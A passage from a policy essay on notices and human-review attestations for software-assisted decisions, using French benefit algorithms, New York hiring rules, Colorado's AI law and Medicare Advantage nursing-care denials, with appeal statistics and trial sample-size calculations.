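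The rulings don't establish that French courts would excuse every missing statement. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in 90% of the cases, and nearly all the cases raised the same difficult question about selection for checks. A claimant might do better if an algorithm had calculated their benefit. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might be wiser to challenge the selection itself as well as the demand for repayment. CNAF's score is the subject of a separate case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that brought that case, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the agency published the source code of its current algorithm in January 2026.

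Asking for details has not worked well either. In 2023 the same research group sent requests about 14 algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to a tool that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Six organisations gave a substantive reply. Five of them refused, and the sixth, the national employment agency, supplied the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

France's public rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached similar conclusions in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024). It cites observers who consider a related duty, to publish the rules of the main algorithms online, largely ineffective in practice. Administrations face no penalty for ignoring it, and even those that comply often publish material the public can't understand. The ombudsman receives few complaints about algorithms, and people mostly contest the result of a decision rather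 than the process behind it, which they can't see. In March 2026 Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of a volunteer group that catalogues public algorithms, told a parliamentary inquiry that administrations still publish very little about these algorithms, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026).

Voiding decisions that lack a notice gives people a strong reason to check for one, but judges may be reluctant to cancel a correct decision over one missing sentence. Colorado leaves enforcement entirely to its attorney general, who can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the organisation 60 days to correct a fixable violation that wasn't knowing or repeated, but a corrected template doesn't help people who have already missed their deadlines.

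Medicare's existing rule on defective notices seems better than either. A plan that sends an invalid notice remains liable for the patient's care, so a missing element costs it money each day, and the patient doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. If notices were also required to explain the software's role, leaving that out would carry the same penalty. The omission would be hard to detect, though, because a letter that doesn't mention software looks the same whether the plan used none or hid it.

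### Why few New York employers posted notices

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have the tool audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

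Those numbers can't show how often employers break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion reached in another way. An employer can conclude that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than that, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Candidates and researchers who find no notice on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one it considers outside the law, or is breaking the law.

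In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Lawmakers could require every large employer or insurer to publish either the notice or a signed declaration that it uses no covered tool, so that people could draw a conclusion when there is no notice. The declaration would have to list the tools the organisation considered and explain why each one fell outside the rule. Organisations that take the law seriously have to make this assessment anyway, though they would object to the paperwork.

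### A label or a description of roles

A yes-or-no label is easy to provide, and an inspector can check for it quickly. France's model wording is essentially a label with a link. It states that the administration made the decision on the basis of an algorithm, gives the algorithm's purpose and explains how to request the rules. The person has to ask to learn how much the algorithm contributed. Notices about an income tax calculation and a prediction about someone's future could open with almost the same sentence, although people have much more reason to question the prediction.

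Labels are also inadequate when software and people both took part in a decision. In the invented case, "automated" leaves out the coordinator, and "not automated" leaves out where day 17 came from. A description of roles avoids this, but organisations can make one so general that it amounts to a label, for example by writing that software "supported our clinical team". Colorado's attorney general can set standards for these descriptions and could prevent this by requiring every description to state what the software produced, who could change it, and what that person looked at before deciding.

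### Which decisions and which tools

The French, Quebec and Australian rules cover both favourable and adverse decisions. This gives outsiders a fuller picture of where organisations use software. But people will mostly ignore notices about decisions they are happy with, and may then overlook a notice about an adverse decision. For individual letters, it is usually better to cover only adverse decisions.

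A duty limited to adverse decisions needs a careful definition of "adverse", because an insurer that approves 10 days of care when the facility asked for 20 may record an approval. Colorado's definition partly addresses this by including decisions that materially reduce or restrict a service, and some that offer materially worse prices or terms. But it would miss the prediction in the invented case, which the tool made at admission, when the plan was approving care. If the approval letter had mentioned the expected 17 days, the patient would have had about two weeks to prepare instead of one day. The duty should therefore also cover approvals that come with a predicted end date.

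Under the French approach, nobody can avoid the notice requirement by arguing that a program isn't AI, but a notice about a spreadsheet that added up three numbers looks much like one about a risk score. Colorado covers a tool only if its output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The tool in the invented case would meet that test, because its prediction fixed the end date. But the plan could argue that the prediction only told the coordinator when to look at the file, and Colorado excludes routine "workflow management" that doesn't materially influence the decision.

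Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If software wrote the physician's one-page summary and left out the chest infection, the omission could easily decide the case. The plan could still argue that the tool required no notice because it had produced no score or recommendation. This exclusion could become a large gap as more organisations use language models to condense long files.

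Organisations will usually judge for themselves whether a tool mattered, as New York's employers did. A drafter can limit this discretion with a presumption. If a decision-maker saw a score, date, recommendation or machine-written summary before deciding, the tool is presumed to have mattered unless the organisation's records show that it made no difference. Colorado's attorney general can adopt presumptions about material influence but cannot remove the statute's exclusions.

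### Where the appeal route goes

Right after stating the decision, the notice should explain how to challenge it and give the deadline as a date and time. If the notice opens with several lines about the organisation's technology, the patient may miss the only part they must act on that day.

A notice can also lead people to the wrong procedure. France's model wording tells them how to request the algorithm's rules. If the administration doesn't answer within a month, they have two months to go to the commission on access to public documents. This procedure can get them documents but can't overturn the decision, so someone who mistook it for an appeal could miss the deadline for appealing. Colorado's adverse-decision notice has to explain how to request human review, but the organisation must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a careful notice would also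 say whether review is available. An insurer's notice should explain the independent appeal separately from any request for information about software.

### Three notices for the same patient

Suppose the plan's records show that the care coordinator opened the therapy notes, that the physician opened only the one-page summary, and that nobody ran the tool again after the infection. The plan might send this:

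> Your coverage for skilled nursing care ends on day 17. A licensed physician reviewed your case and decided that you no longer need this care. We do not use artificial intelligence to deny care.

This notice is misleading, although the plan could defend each sentence because a physician did sign and the tool could not end cover by itself. The patient will probably conclude that the physician considered the infection and that no software was involved in setting the date. A company can send a notice like this without intending to deceive, when someone writes a template from its policy and nobody compares it with what happened in each case. Such notices are also risky for the plan, since UnitedHealth and Humana are in court over similar assurances.

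A more cautious plan might send this instead:

> We may use automated tools, including artificial intelligence, to help our staff make some coverage decisions. Qualified professionals oversee the use of these tools. Visit our website to learn more.

A notice that a health plan "may" use software in "some" decisions is true, but a patient can't learn from it whether software was used in their own case. The plan could send the same words to a patient whose file no software had touched. Lawyers have good reason to like this wording, because "may" and "some" make it nearly impossible to prove false. It would probably satisfy several of the rules that require only a general disclosure.

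An adequate notice is longer, but still fits on one page:

> We will stop paying for your nursing facility care after day 17. If you disagree, you have until noon tomorrow, day 16, to appeal by calling [number]. The reviewer is independent of us. Your care can continue during the appeal, but if you lose, you may have to pay for care after day 17. We are ending payment because we believe you no longer need daily skilled nursing or therapy, based on [facts from your record]. When you were admitted, a computer program predicted a 17-day stay from your age, diagnosis, living situation and mobility. We did not update the prediction after your chest infection. A care coordinator read your therapy notes and recommended ending coverage. A physician approved this after reading a one-page summary, not your full record.

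The family can see from the last paragraph that the physician may not have known about the infection, and can ask the facility to send the relevant notes to the independent reviewer. The notice leaves out the program's name, version and developer, which a lawyer might want but the patient doesn't need by noon. Colorado sensibly makes those details available on request.

The account of roles would fit in the optional space on Medicare's standard form. The reason is harder to include because patients currently receive it only after they appeal. CMS would have to change that for every patient to get a letter like this one.

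Few insurers would include the final sentence voluntarily. A plan that had to include it would have a strong incentive to make its physicians open the full record, which would be good if they then read it. But some might open the file for two seconds just so the plan could claim more in the letter. The plan should therefore base the wording on its access logs, since staff will otherwise soon paste the most flattering version into every letter. It should write "opened" unless it has evidence that the physician read the record.

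The bracketed facts are another weak point. Rushed staff may fill the space with a stock phrase such as "you have made progress in therapy". That wouldn't show that Medicare coverage should end, because a patient who has made progress may still need skilled care. The account of the software might also distract people into using their one telephone call to attack the prediction, when the reviewer will ask whether they still need a nurse or a therapist. The notice therefore gives the reason for the coverage decision before it mentions the program. A plan should test the wording on patients and relatives to see whether they know what to do next.

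## Whether a notice changes how often people contest decisions

Telling patients that software helped to end their insurance cover might lead more of them to appeal, because they distrust the software, or fewer, because they assume a computer has no reason to treat them unfairly. Researchers have studied how people feel about machine decisions, and what they say they would choose, far more than what they do after reading such a notice. Feelings and stated choices don't predict appeals well, because someone can be angry about a decision and still not contest it.

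### How people feel about machine decisions

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Eleven studies concerned criminal justice and seven work. Almost all the data came from Western democracies. Some researchers asked whether the outcome was fair and others whether the process was, so the results are hard to combine into one prediction about an insurance letter.

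The experiments by Binns and colleagues came closer to the situation of someone who has just been refused, because every fictional decision went against the person. They also varied the explanation, for example by listing how much each fact had counted. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. A patient receives only one letter, so small differences in wording may matter less than drafters hope.

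Evidence is mixed on whether human involvement makes a decision seem fairer. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, summarise several earlier experiments. In one, Lavanchy and colleagues found that applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring that involved a person, even when both performed equally well. In another, Yurrita and colleagues found that adding a human supervisor to an automated loan decision didn't change how fair people thought it was, although people valued explanations and a way to contest the result. This may be partly because a supervisor doesn't necessarily decide anything. If so, a notice that "qualified professionals oversee" a tool may reassure people less than insurers expect.

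People can also feel fairly treated when they haven't been. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had a say, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. An insurer could therefore improve its fairness ratings with an appeal process that never corrected a decision. Some of Binns and colleagues' participants felt less wronged when they considered that a decision was automated. Telling patients that a decision was automated could have the same effect, and some who had good grounds to appeal might then accept the decision.

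### What job seekers said they would choose

Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features of each system, a method called a conjoint experiment, to estimate how much each feature affects the choice on average.

| Feature | Average increase in the chance of being chosen |
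|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

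These job seekers valued having a human in charge of the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. This large effect suggests that many people would react to being told whether a human or a machine decided.

The job seekers may not have considered what the human would do, though. When AI screens applicants first, no person sees the applications it rejects, so the human can't correct a wrongful rejection at that stage. Yet people had only a three-point preference for the system in which a human sees every application, and this preference didn't grow when the software made more mistakes. Many of them may have responded to the words "human decides", which both descriptions contained. An organisation whose reviewers routinely approve the software's decisions could use those words too.

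People didn't value an appeal more when the error rate was higher, either. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value these procedures partly for their own sake. They also acknowledge that applicants might expect appeals to work badly in a system that makes many errors, or might take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

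The experiment did not measure how often people contest decisions. Nobody in it lost a job or filed an appeal, and the features required nothing of participants, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and probably few of them were as old or as ill as the patient in the invented case. Their opinions also differed from their intentions. On a five-point scale, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24.

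### What people did when a notice mentioned automation

Studies that add a notice of automation to real decisions and count the appeals are hard to find. The closest example comes from Meta, which owns Instagram. In January 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions about posts, ruled on a case in which the company's software had mistakenly removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. The board recommended that Meta tell people when it used automation against their posts.

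Meta wanted to test labelling decisions as automated or human before adopting it. In its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta said that people already had different expectations of automated and manual review, so a label might confuse them. It also said it usually let software remove posts only when the software was at least as accurate as its reviewers. If so, people who appealed just because they distrusted the software would often be wrong. Many decisions also didn't fit either label, such as when a reviewer removed one post and software then removed identical copies.

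From September to November 2021, Meta told a small set of people whether automation or human review had led to the removal of their content. During the test, Meta (2021) said it would examine whether people better understood who had made the decision, and would watch for a rise in appeals and repeat violations. Afterwards, Meta announced that it would go ahead with the messages, having analysed how fair people found the process and whether appeals or later violations had decreased. Meta evidently found nothing bad enough to stop the launch, but the announcement didn't give the number of appeals, so appeals could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

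The later launches are less informative than the experiment. Meta planned to study the message's effects through a pilot in selected places, and reported that the pilot had begun in France (Meta, 2022). But the French notices also added details about the rule the person had broken and possible legal consequences, so any change in appeals there could have come from those details rather than from the message. By February 2023 the message was in use on Facebook worldwide, and Meta marked the recommendation as complete without reporting the message's effect on appeals (Meta, 2023). Meta had said it would brief the Oversight Board on the findings, so figures probably exist, and publishing them would be an easy way to improve the evidence.

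Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that information often changes behaviour less than people expect. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which readers said they wanted explanations for news recommendations but opened no more articles when they got them. The Cigna patient who received a letter naming the PxDx algorithm says it meant nothing at the time. One case proves very little, but any estimate of a label's effect has to allow for people who read it without understanding what it means.

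### How often people appeal now

As a baseline, people appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, or about 470,000, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF. In 2023, people appealed 11.7% of 3.2 million denials, and insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed denials, according to the American Hospital Association's summary of KFF's analysis.

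Individual insurers differ widely from these averages. In 2024 the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The published data don't separate nursing facility stays from other services, so the appeal rate for patients like the one in the invented case could be much higher or lower than 11.5%. KFF's figures are also for appeals to the insurer, while that patient would appeal to an independent reviewer. CMS is collecting more detailed data from some plans this year and expects to require it from all plans in 2027.

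Appeals have become more common even without a notice about software. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials, and by 2024 that share had risen by four percentage points. If a plan had introduced a notice during those years and compared appeals before and after, it might have credited the notice with a rise that would have happened anyway.

As appeals rose, their success rate stayed above 80% every year. It should have fallen if the extra appeals had come mostly from people with weak cases, so many people who wouldn't have appealed in 2019 may have had cases about as strong as those of the people who did. This is only suggestive, because the denials may also have changed.

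### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs who sued UnitedHealth cite patients' success in over 90% of appeals as evidence that nH Predict was inaccurate. That figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed, so it doesn't show how often the software is wrong overall.

Suppose an insurer denies care to 1,000 patients, 20 of them appeal, and 18 win. The reversal rate is 90%, but those reversals amount to only 1.8% of the denials. The other 980 denials might be almost all correct or almost all wrong. The reversal rate would be a good estimate of the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong only if the patients who appealed had cases much like everyone else's.

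In Medicare Advantage, people appeal about 12% of denials and win about 80% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reverse about 9.6% of all denials and uphold about 2.4% after an appeal. The other 88% are never appealed, so the share of all denials that ought to be reversed could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all the unappealed ones would be upheld on appeal, to 97.6%, if none would. Narrowing this range requires evidence about people who didn't appeal.

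Decisions that nobody appeals are not necessarily correct, because the people with the strongest cases may not be the ones who appeal. As Huq argued, money and access to information may determine who appeals more than merit does. Data from traditional Medicare in 2022 partly support the idea that stronger cases are the ones appealed. People appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies but won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Kaiser does not fit this pattern, since it had both the fewest appeals among the Medicare Advantage insurers and the lowest success rate.

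A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse it on the evidence it had. KFF also counts partial reversals as overturned denials. A patient's condition can change between the denial and the appeal, and an insurer may pay a small claim because fighting it would cost more. A denial upheld on appeal can also be wrong.

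The software's error rate is even harder to judge, because it has to count forecasts that never led to a denial. If nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay and the patient goes home contentedly after 17 days, there is nothing to appeal. The plaintiffs' 90% figure is also not far above the rate across Medicare Advantage, where insurers overturned about 81% of appealed prior authorization denials in 2024, whether or not software had contributed. The two figures may cover different kinds of appeal, but they are similar enough that the plaintiffs' figure is weak evidence about nH Predict in particular.

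Still, an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed. It could draw 400 of them at random and ask independent clinicians to decide each case from the full record. If the clinicians would have approved care in 120 cases, or 30%, the share among all unappealed denials would probably be between about 26% and 35%. The insurer could do this in a few weeks, and would learn far more from it than from another year of appeal statistics.

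### Where a label could make a difference

To appeal, a patient has to receive the letter in time, realise that the decision can be challenged, think it is worth challenging, and manage to file. People drop out at each step. Lyons and colleagues report, for example, that in Myers West's survey of social media users, 230 people appealed and slightly more chose not to.

An invented example shows how the losses multiply. Suppose 100 patients lose cover and 90 of them read the letter in time. If 80% of those understand that they can appeal, 72 remain. If 40% of the 72 think an appeal is worthwhile, about 29 want to appeal. If 42% of those manage to file before the deadline, there are about 12 appeals.

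A label would act mainly on the third step, by giving people a reason to think the decision might be wrong. To raise appeals from 12 to 14, it would have to increase the share who think an appeal worthwhile from 40% to about 46%, assuming the newly persuaded are as able to file as everyone else. They may be less able, because someone who needed a label to become suspicious might also have less help or less experience dealing with insurers.

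The same label could cause people to drop out at other steps. It makes the letter longer, so some may overlook the deadline. Others may think a computer's calculation must be correct, or that there is no point arguing with a machine. A statement that a physician read the full record could also discourage appeals, which would be a good result if the physician had decided correctly.

A more detailed notice can also improve an appeal without making one more likely. For example, it might prompt a family that was already going to appeal to have the right medical notes sent. Those notes could decide whether the patient wins, but counting appeals would miss this benefit.

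### Other ways to get wrong decisions corrected

Several other changes act on steps that a label leaves alone.

| Change | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying that software was used | Prompts some people to question the decision | Doesn't help anyone file |
| Simpler form or a telephone appeal | Saves effort when time is short | People may still think an appeal is pointless |
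| Help from an adviser or facility staff | Can cover reading the letter, gathering evidence and filing | Takes staff time and has to reach people within hours or days |
| Automatic review | Requires nothing from the patient | Creates many more cases and could become rubber-stamp review |

The patient in the invented case can already appeal by telephone, so a simpler form would help little. The hard part for the patient is getting the right medical notes to the reviewer within about a day while ill. A nurse or adviser who rang every patient on the day of the letter could help with that, and would also reach people who never opened the envelope. These calls would probably lead to more successful appeals than a sentence about software, though they would need testing too.

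Better forms can also improve the reviews themselves. Meta ran experiments that let people add context to an appeal and found that this kind of structured information may make reviews more accurate. For a nursing facility patient, a reviewer could ask whether anything had changed since admission, which would bring up the infection straight away. Meta also concluded, from interviews with people who had appealed or similar research, that a review has to work more like a dialogue for people to feel heard.

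Automatic review is the most ambitious option because it removes every step the patient has to take. In 2024, about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials were not appealed. If a clinician spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 1.2 million hours a year, or roughly 600 full-time reviewers, a large but not unreasonable number for a programme of this size. A regulator could start with decisions to end care already under way, where delay does the most harm. The reviewers would need to be independent and see the full record, or the plan would be paying for a review that was only a formality.

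### How to test a notice

A health plan could test whether a notice changes how often patients appeal by randomly assigning them to get its current letter or the same letter with the notice added. Suppose 12% of patients appeal after the current letter, and the plan wants to detect a rise to 14%. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means the trial would detect a real rise of that size four times in five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if the notice had no effect.

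The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two appeal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error level and power. With rates of 0.12 and 0.14, the result is about 4,400 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects require very large trials.

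| Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Appeals rise from 12% to 16% | About 1,200 |
| Appeals rise from 12% to 14% | About 4,400 |
| Appeals rise from 12% to 13% | About 17,200 |
| Successful appeals rise from 9.6% to 11.2% of denials | About 5,700 |

Even the trial in the second row would involve only about 0.2% of a year's Medicare Advantage denials. A large insurer could easily run it, and CMS could run it across several insurers.

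The notice has to be true, so researchers can't randomly tell patients that a machine or a physician made the decision. They can choose cases in which software proposed the end date and randomly vary whether the letter mentions it. Comparing appeals against software-assisted decisions with those against other decisions would be misleading, because insurers may use software for different kinds of cases.

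A third group could receive the fuller description of what the software produced and what each person examined, and a fourth could receive the current letter and a call from an adviser. Each extra group would need at least 4,400 more people. Adding these groups would be worth the expense, because a trial of the label alone can't show whether a plan would do more good by spending the money on help instead.

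Patients in the same nursing facility may talk to each other, and staff who notice the new wording may start helping everyone appeal. Assigning whole facilities to one letter or the other would reduce this problem but require more patients, because those in the same facility tend to behave alike. With 20 patients per facility and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial would need 1 + (19 × 0.02), or 1.38, times as many people, which is about 6,100 in each group.

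### Why more appeals is not enough

An extra appeal helps a patient only if it corrects a wrong decision. Among 4,400 patients, a rise from 12% to 14% means 88 more appeals. If 70 of them succeed, the notice has helped many people who were going without care that the plan should have covered. If only five do, most of the people who appealed because of the notice spent time on it for nothing, and some may have to pay for care they received while they waited. Extra appeals also take up reviewers' time, which could delay patients with stronger cases.

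The trial should therefore count successful appeals as a share of everyone who got a letter. Dividing the increase in successful appeals by the increase in all appeals then gives the success rate of the additional ones. If all appeals rose from 12% to 14% of denials and successful appeals rose from 9.6% to 11.2%, the additional appeals succeeded 80% of the time (1.6 ÷ 2). This calculation assumes that the notice adds appeals without discouraging other people from appealing or changing how well people argue. If that assumption held, the result would also be some of the first good evidence about the 88% of denials that nobody appeals now.

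A notice might also succeed even if appeals fall, because people who learn that a physician examined their full record might reasonably accept a correct decision. Meta looked for a decrease in appeals in its own test, and a company can have good and bad reasons to want one. To tell a good decrease from a bad one, independent clinicians should review a random sample of decisions from every group in the trial, including patients who didn't appeal. They could then count how many patients accepted a wrong denial and how many contested a correct one.

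The most valuable effect of requiring notices might be that plans review cases more carefully because they have to describe each review. Fewer wrong denials would then reach patients, and appeals could drop as a result. A trial that randomises patients within one plan would miss this improvement, because the same physicians decide the cases in both groups. CMS could look for it by introducing the requirement at different plans on randomly chosen dates and comparing how many of their denials independent clinicians would reverse.

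## What an attestation of human review should contain

A patient cannot check a health plan's claim that a physician read the full record. An attestation is a signed statement, with consequences if false, that an identifiable person carried out a specified review. Iowa's attestation covers the reviewer's qualifications and Washington's denial notices give credentials, but neither state requires insurers to list the records the reviewer opened. A more useful attestation would translate what the law means by human involvement into facts that somebody can check.

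### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written one of the more precise definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions cover significant decisions that a business makes from software's output "without human involvement". Under the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with "any other information that is relevant", and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The CPPA's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, but businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions.

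A reviewer has to meet all of these conditions. An expert who can't change the result doesn't qualify, and neither does a manager with full authority who looks only at the score.

An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed this to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, partly to make the rules simpler for businesses. Critics objected that a bare minimum of human involvement would now exempt a system, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". It added that reviewers needn't look at all the information, and that a business using covered software can't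 "self-certify out of coverage".

The reply about time is helpful, but it appears in a response to comments rather than in the regulation, so a court might give it less weight. Businesses still initially decide whether their own reviewers do enough, and an outsider may never learn when they get it wrong.

The physician in the invented case had the authority to change the end date and presumably understood the prediction. It is less clear whether a one-page summary provided enough information beyond the prediction. The therapy notes were plainly relevant, but the agency doesn't expect a reviewer to read everything. The patient couldn't rely on these rules anyway, because the agency removed insurance from its list of significant decisions.

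### The UK's definition

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test has applied in full since 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide whether a quick sign-off is enough.

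The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not entirely automated if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the result, apparently even if nobody uses that opportunity.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the usual test for human involvement in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, and consider the relevant data. The reviewer needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The ICO expects this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count as involvement. It also tells organisations to record how the reviewer took part. The law firm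 Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

California, the ICO and the European guidelines in WP251 all look for competence, authority and attention to relevant information in a reviewer. None of them sets a minimum time or requires reviewers to form a view before they see the software's output. Organisations can also interpret words like "meaningful" generously. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but those answers don't show how many reviewers opened a file.

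In UK law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a duty under data protection law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public bodies by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and a law firm. An organisation could use a good attestation as evidence for both.

### What a reviewer can attest about one case

| Statement | Legal test it helps to answer | Record to check it against |
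|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the case, and when | UK: involvement before the decision takes effect | Login and decision times |
| The reviewer's qualifications and training on the tool | California and UK: able to interpret the output | Licence registers, training records |
| Which records the reviewer opened | California and UK: considered other relevant information | File access log |
| Whether the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the output | Neither requires it | Times of the recorded view and of the output's display |
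| How long the review took | California: necessary time | Activity log |
| Whether the reviewer could depart from the output without penalty | California and UK: authority to change the decision | Job description, targets, pay rules |
| The reasons, including evidence against the decision | California and UK: analysis of the case | The underlying file |

Software should fill in the times and the list of documents from its logs. This saves work and prevents a tired reviewer from ticking "full record" out of habit. The reviewer should be able to add what the logs miss, such as a phone call to the nursing facility, but not delete entries.

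The recorded first view is the strongest item on the list, although neither legal test requires it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software development, makes it a condition of effective review and suggests measuring how often these first views differ from the machine's recommendation. A reviewer who writes "needs another week of daily therapy" before seeing a 17-day prediction must keep that view or explain the change. The attestation should include the first view and the explanation for any change.

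Reviewers can't fully answer the question about penalties, because they may know they have the power to disagree but not whether their manager counts disagreements when setting bonuses. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarises the ICO's earlier view that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns more specifically about harm to reviewers' careers from throughput targets. A physician who takes 25 minutes to justify a longer stay might fall behind on such a target without breaking any rule. The reviewer should therefore report any pressure they know of, and the organisation should attest to how it sets targets and pay.

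### The physician's attestation

Here are two attestations that the physician in the invented case might have signed on day 14.

| Item | The physician read only the summary | The physician read the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Physician 0417, employed by the plan's contractor | Same |
| Qualifications | Licensed; board-certified in family medicine; trained on the prediction tool | Same |
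| Records opened | One-page summary | Summary, nursing notes, therapy notes, treatment record for the chest infection |
| View before seeing the prediction | None; the summary displayed it | "Needs daily therapy for about another week", recorded two minutes before the prediction appeared |
| Time | 2 minutes 50 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Freedom to depart from the prediction | Could refuse to sign or set a later date; knows of no penalty | Same |
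| Decision and reasons | End cover after day 17; the summary reports progress in therapy | Continue cover and reassess on day 21; the infection interrupted therapy, and the patient can't get from bed to chair without help |

Another careful physician might have read the same record and still ended coverage on day 17. That physician would then have to explain in the attestation why a patient who couldn't get out of bed alone no longer needed skilled care, and an independent reviewer could judge the explanation.

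The middle column is an honest attestation of a poor review. It would be enough to refute a claim that the physician had considered the patient's full history. The form's most useful effect may be that some physicians, uncomfortable signing such an attestation, would open the therapy notes first.

A signature alone shouldn't let the plan claim that a human reviewed the decision. A regulator could set a minimum for each type of decision. For ending nursing care, the form might have to show that the reviewer opened the current clinical notes and recorded a view before seeing the predicted date. If a signed form didn't meet the minimum, the decision would be classed as made by software.

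### What the organisation has to attest

A physician can report spending under three minutes on a case but can't explain why there was no more time, because somebody else decided how many physicians to hire. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates oversight of individual cases, of the whole system, and of legal compliance. In its hiring example, the person who handles an applicant can ignore the AI's evaluation, while the people at the other two levels can stop the AI from evaluating anyone. An attestation should follow the same division, with the organisation signing for whatever an individual reviewer can't see or control.

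Suppose the contractor in the invented case attests to the following.

| Subject | The contractor's figures |
|---|---|
| Workload | 10 physicians, each with 6 hours a day for reviews; 1,200 cases a day |
| Override rate | Physicians change 1% of predicted end dates |
| Seeded-error test | Physicians caught 45 of 60 wrong predictions and overturned 6 of 60 correct ones |
| Protection | No target, bonus or disciplinary rule depends on speed or on agreement with the tool |

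Workload is the easiest to check. The time available for each case is

10 reviewers × 6 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,200 cases = 3 minutes.

If the full record takes 20 minutes to read, the physicians could read at most 180 records a day, and only if they spent no time on the other 1,020 cases. If every other case takes at least one minute, the limit falls to 126, or about one case in ten. To read all 1,200 records, the contractor would need 400 hours a day, or 67 physicians. An auditor therefore doesn't need to open any files to reject a claim that physicians read every record.

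The contractor could respond that easy cases need less than 20 minutes, or that its software approves many requests before they reach a physician. Both responses are reasonable, so the contractor should count only the cases that physicians decide and give the review time for each type of case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises against putting an action in a queue for human approval if a competent reviewer needs more time than the queue allows. An insurer whose reviewers have too little time can hire more of them, send them fewer cases, or, if the law allows software to decide, admit that the software is deciding.

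### Reading the test results

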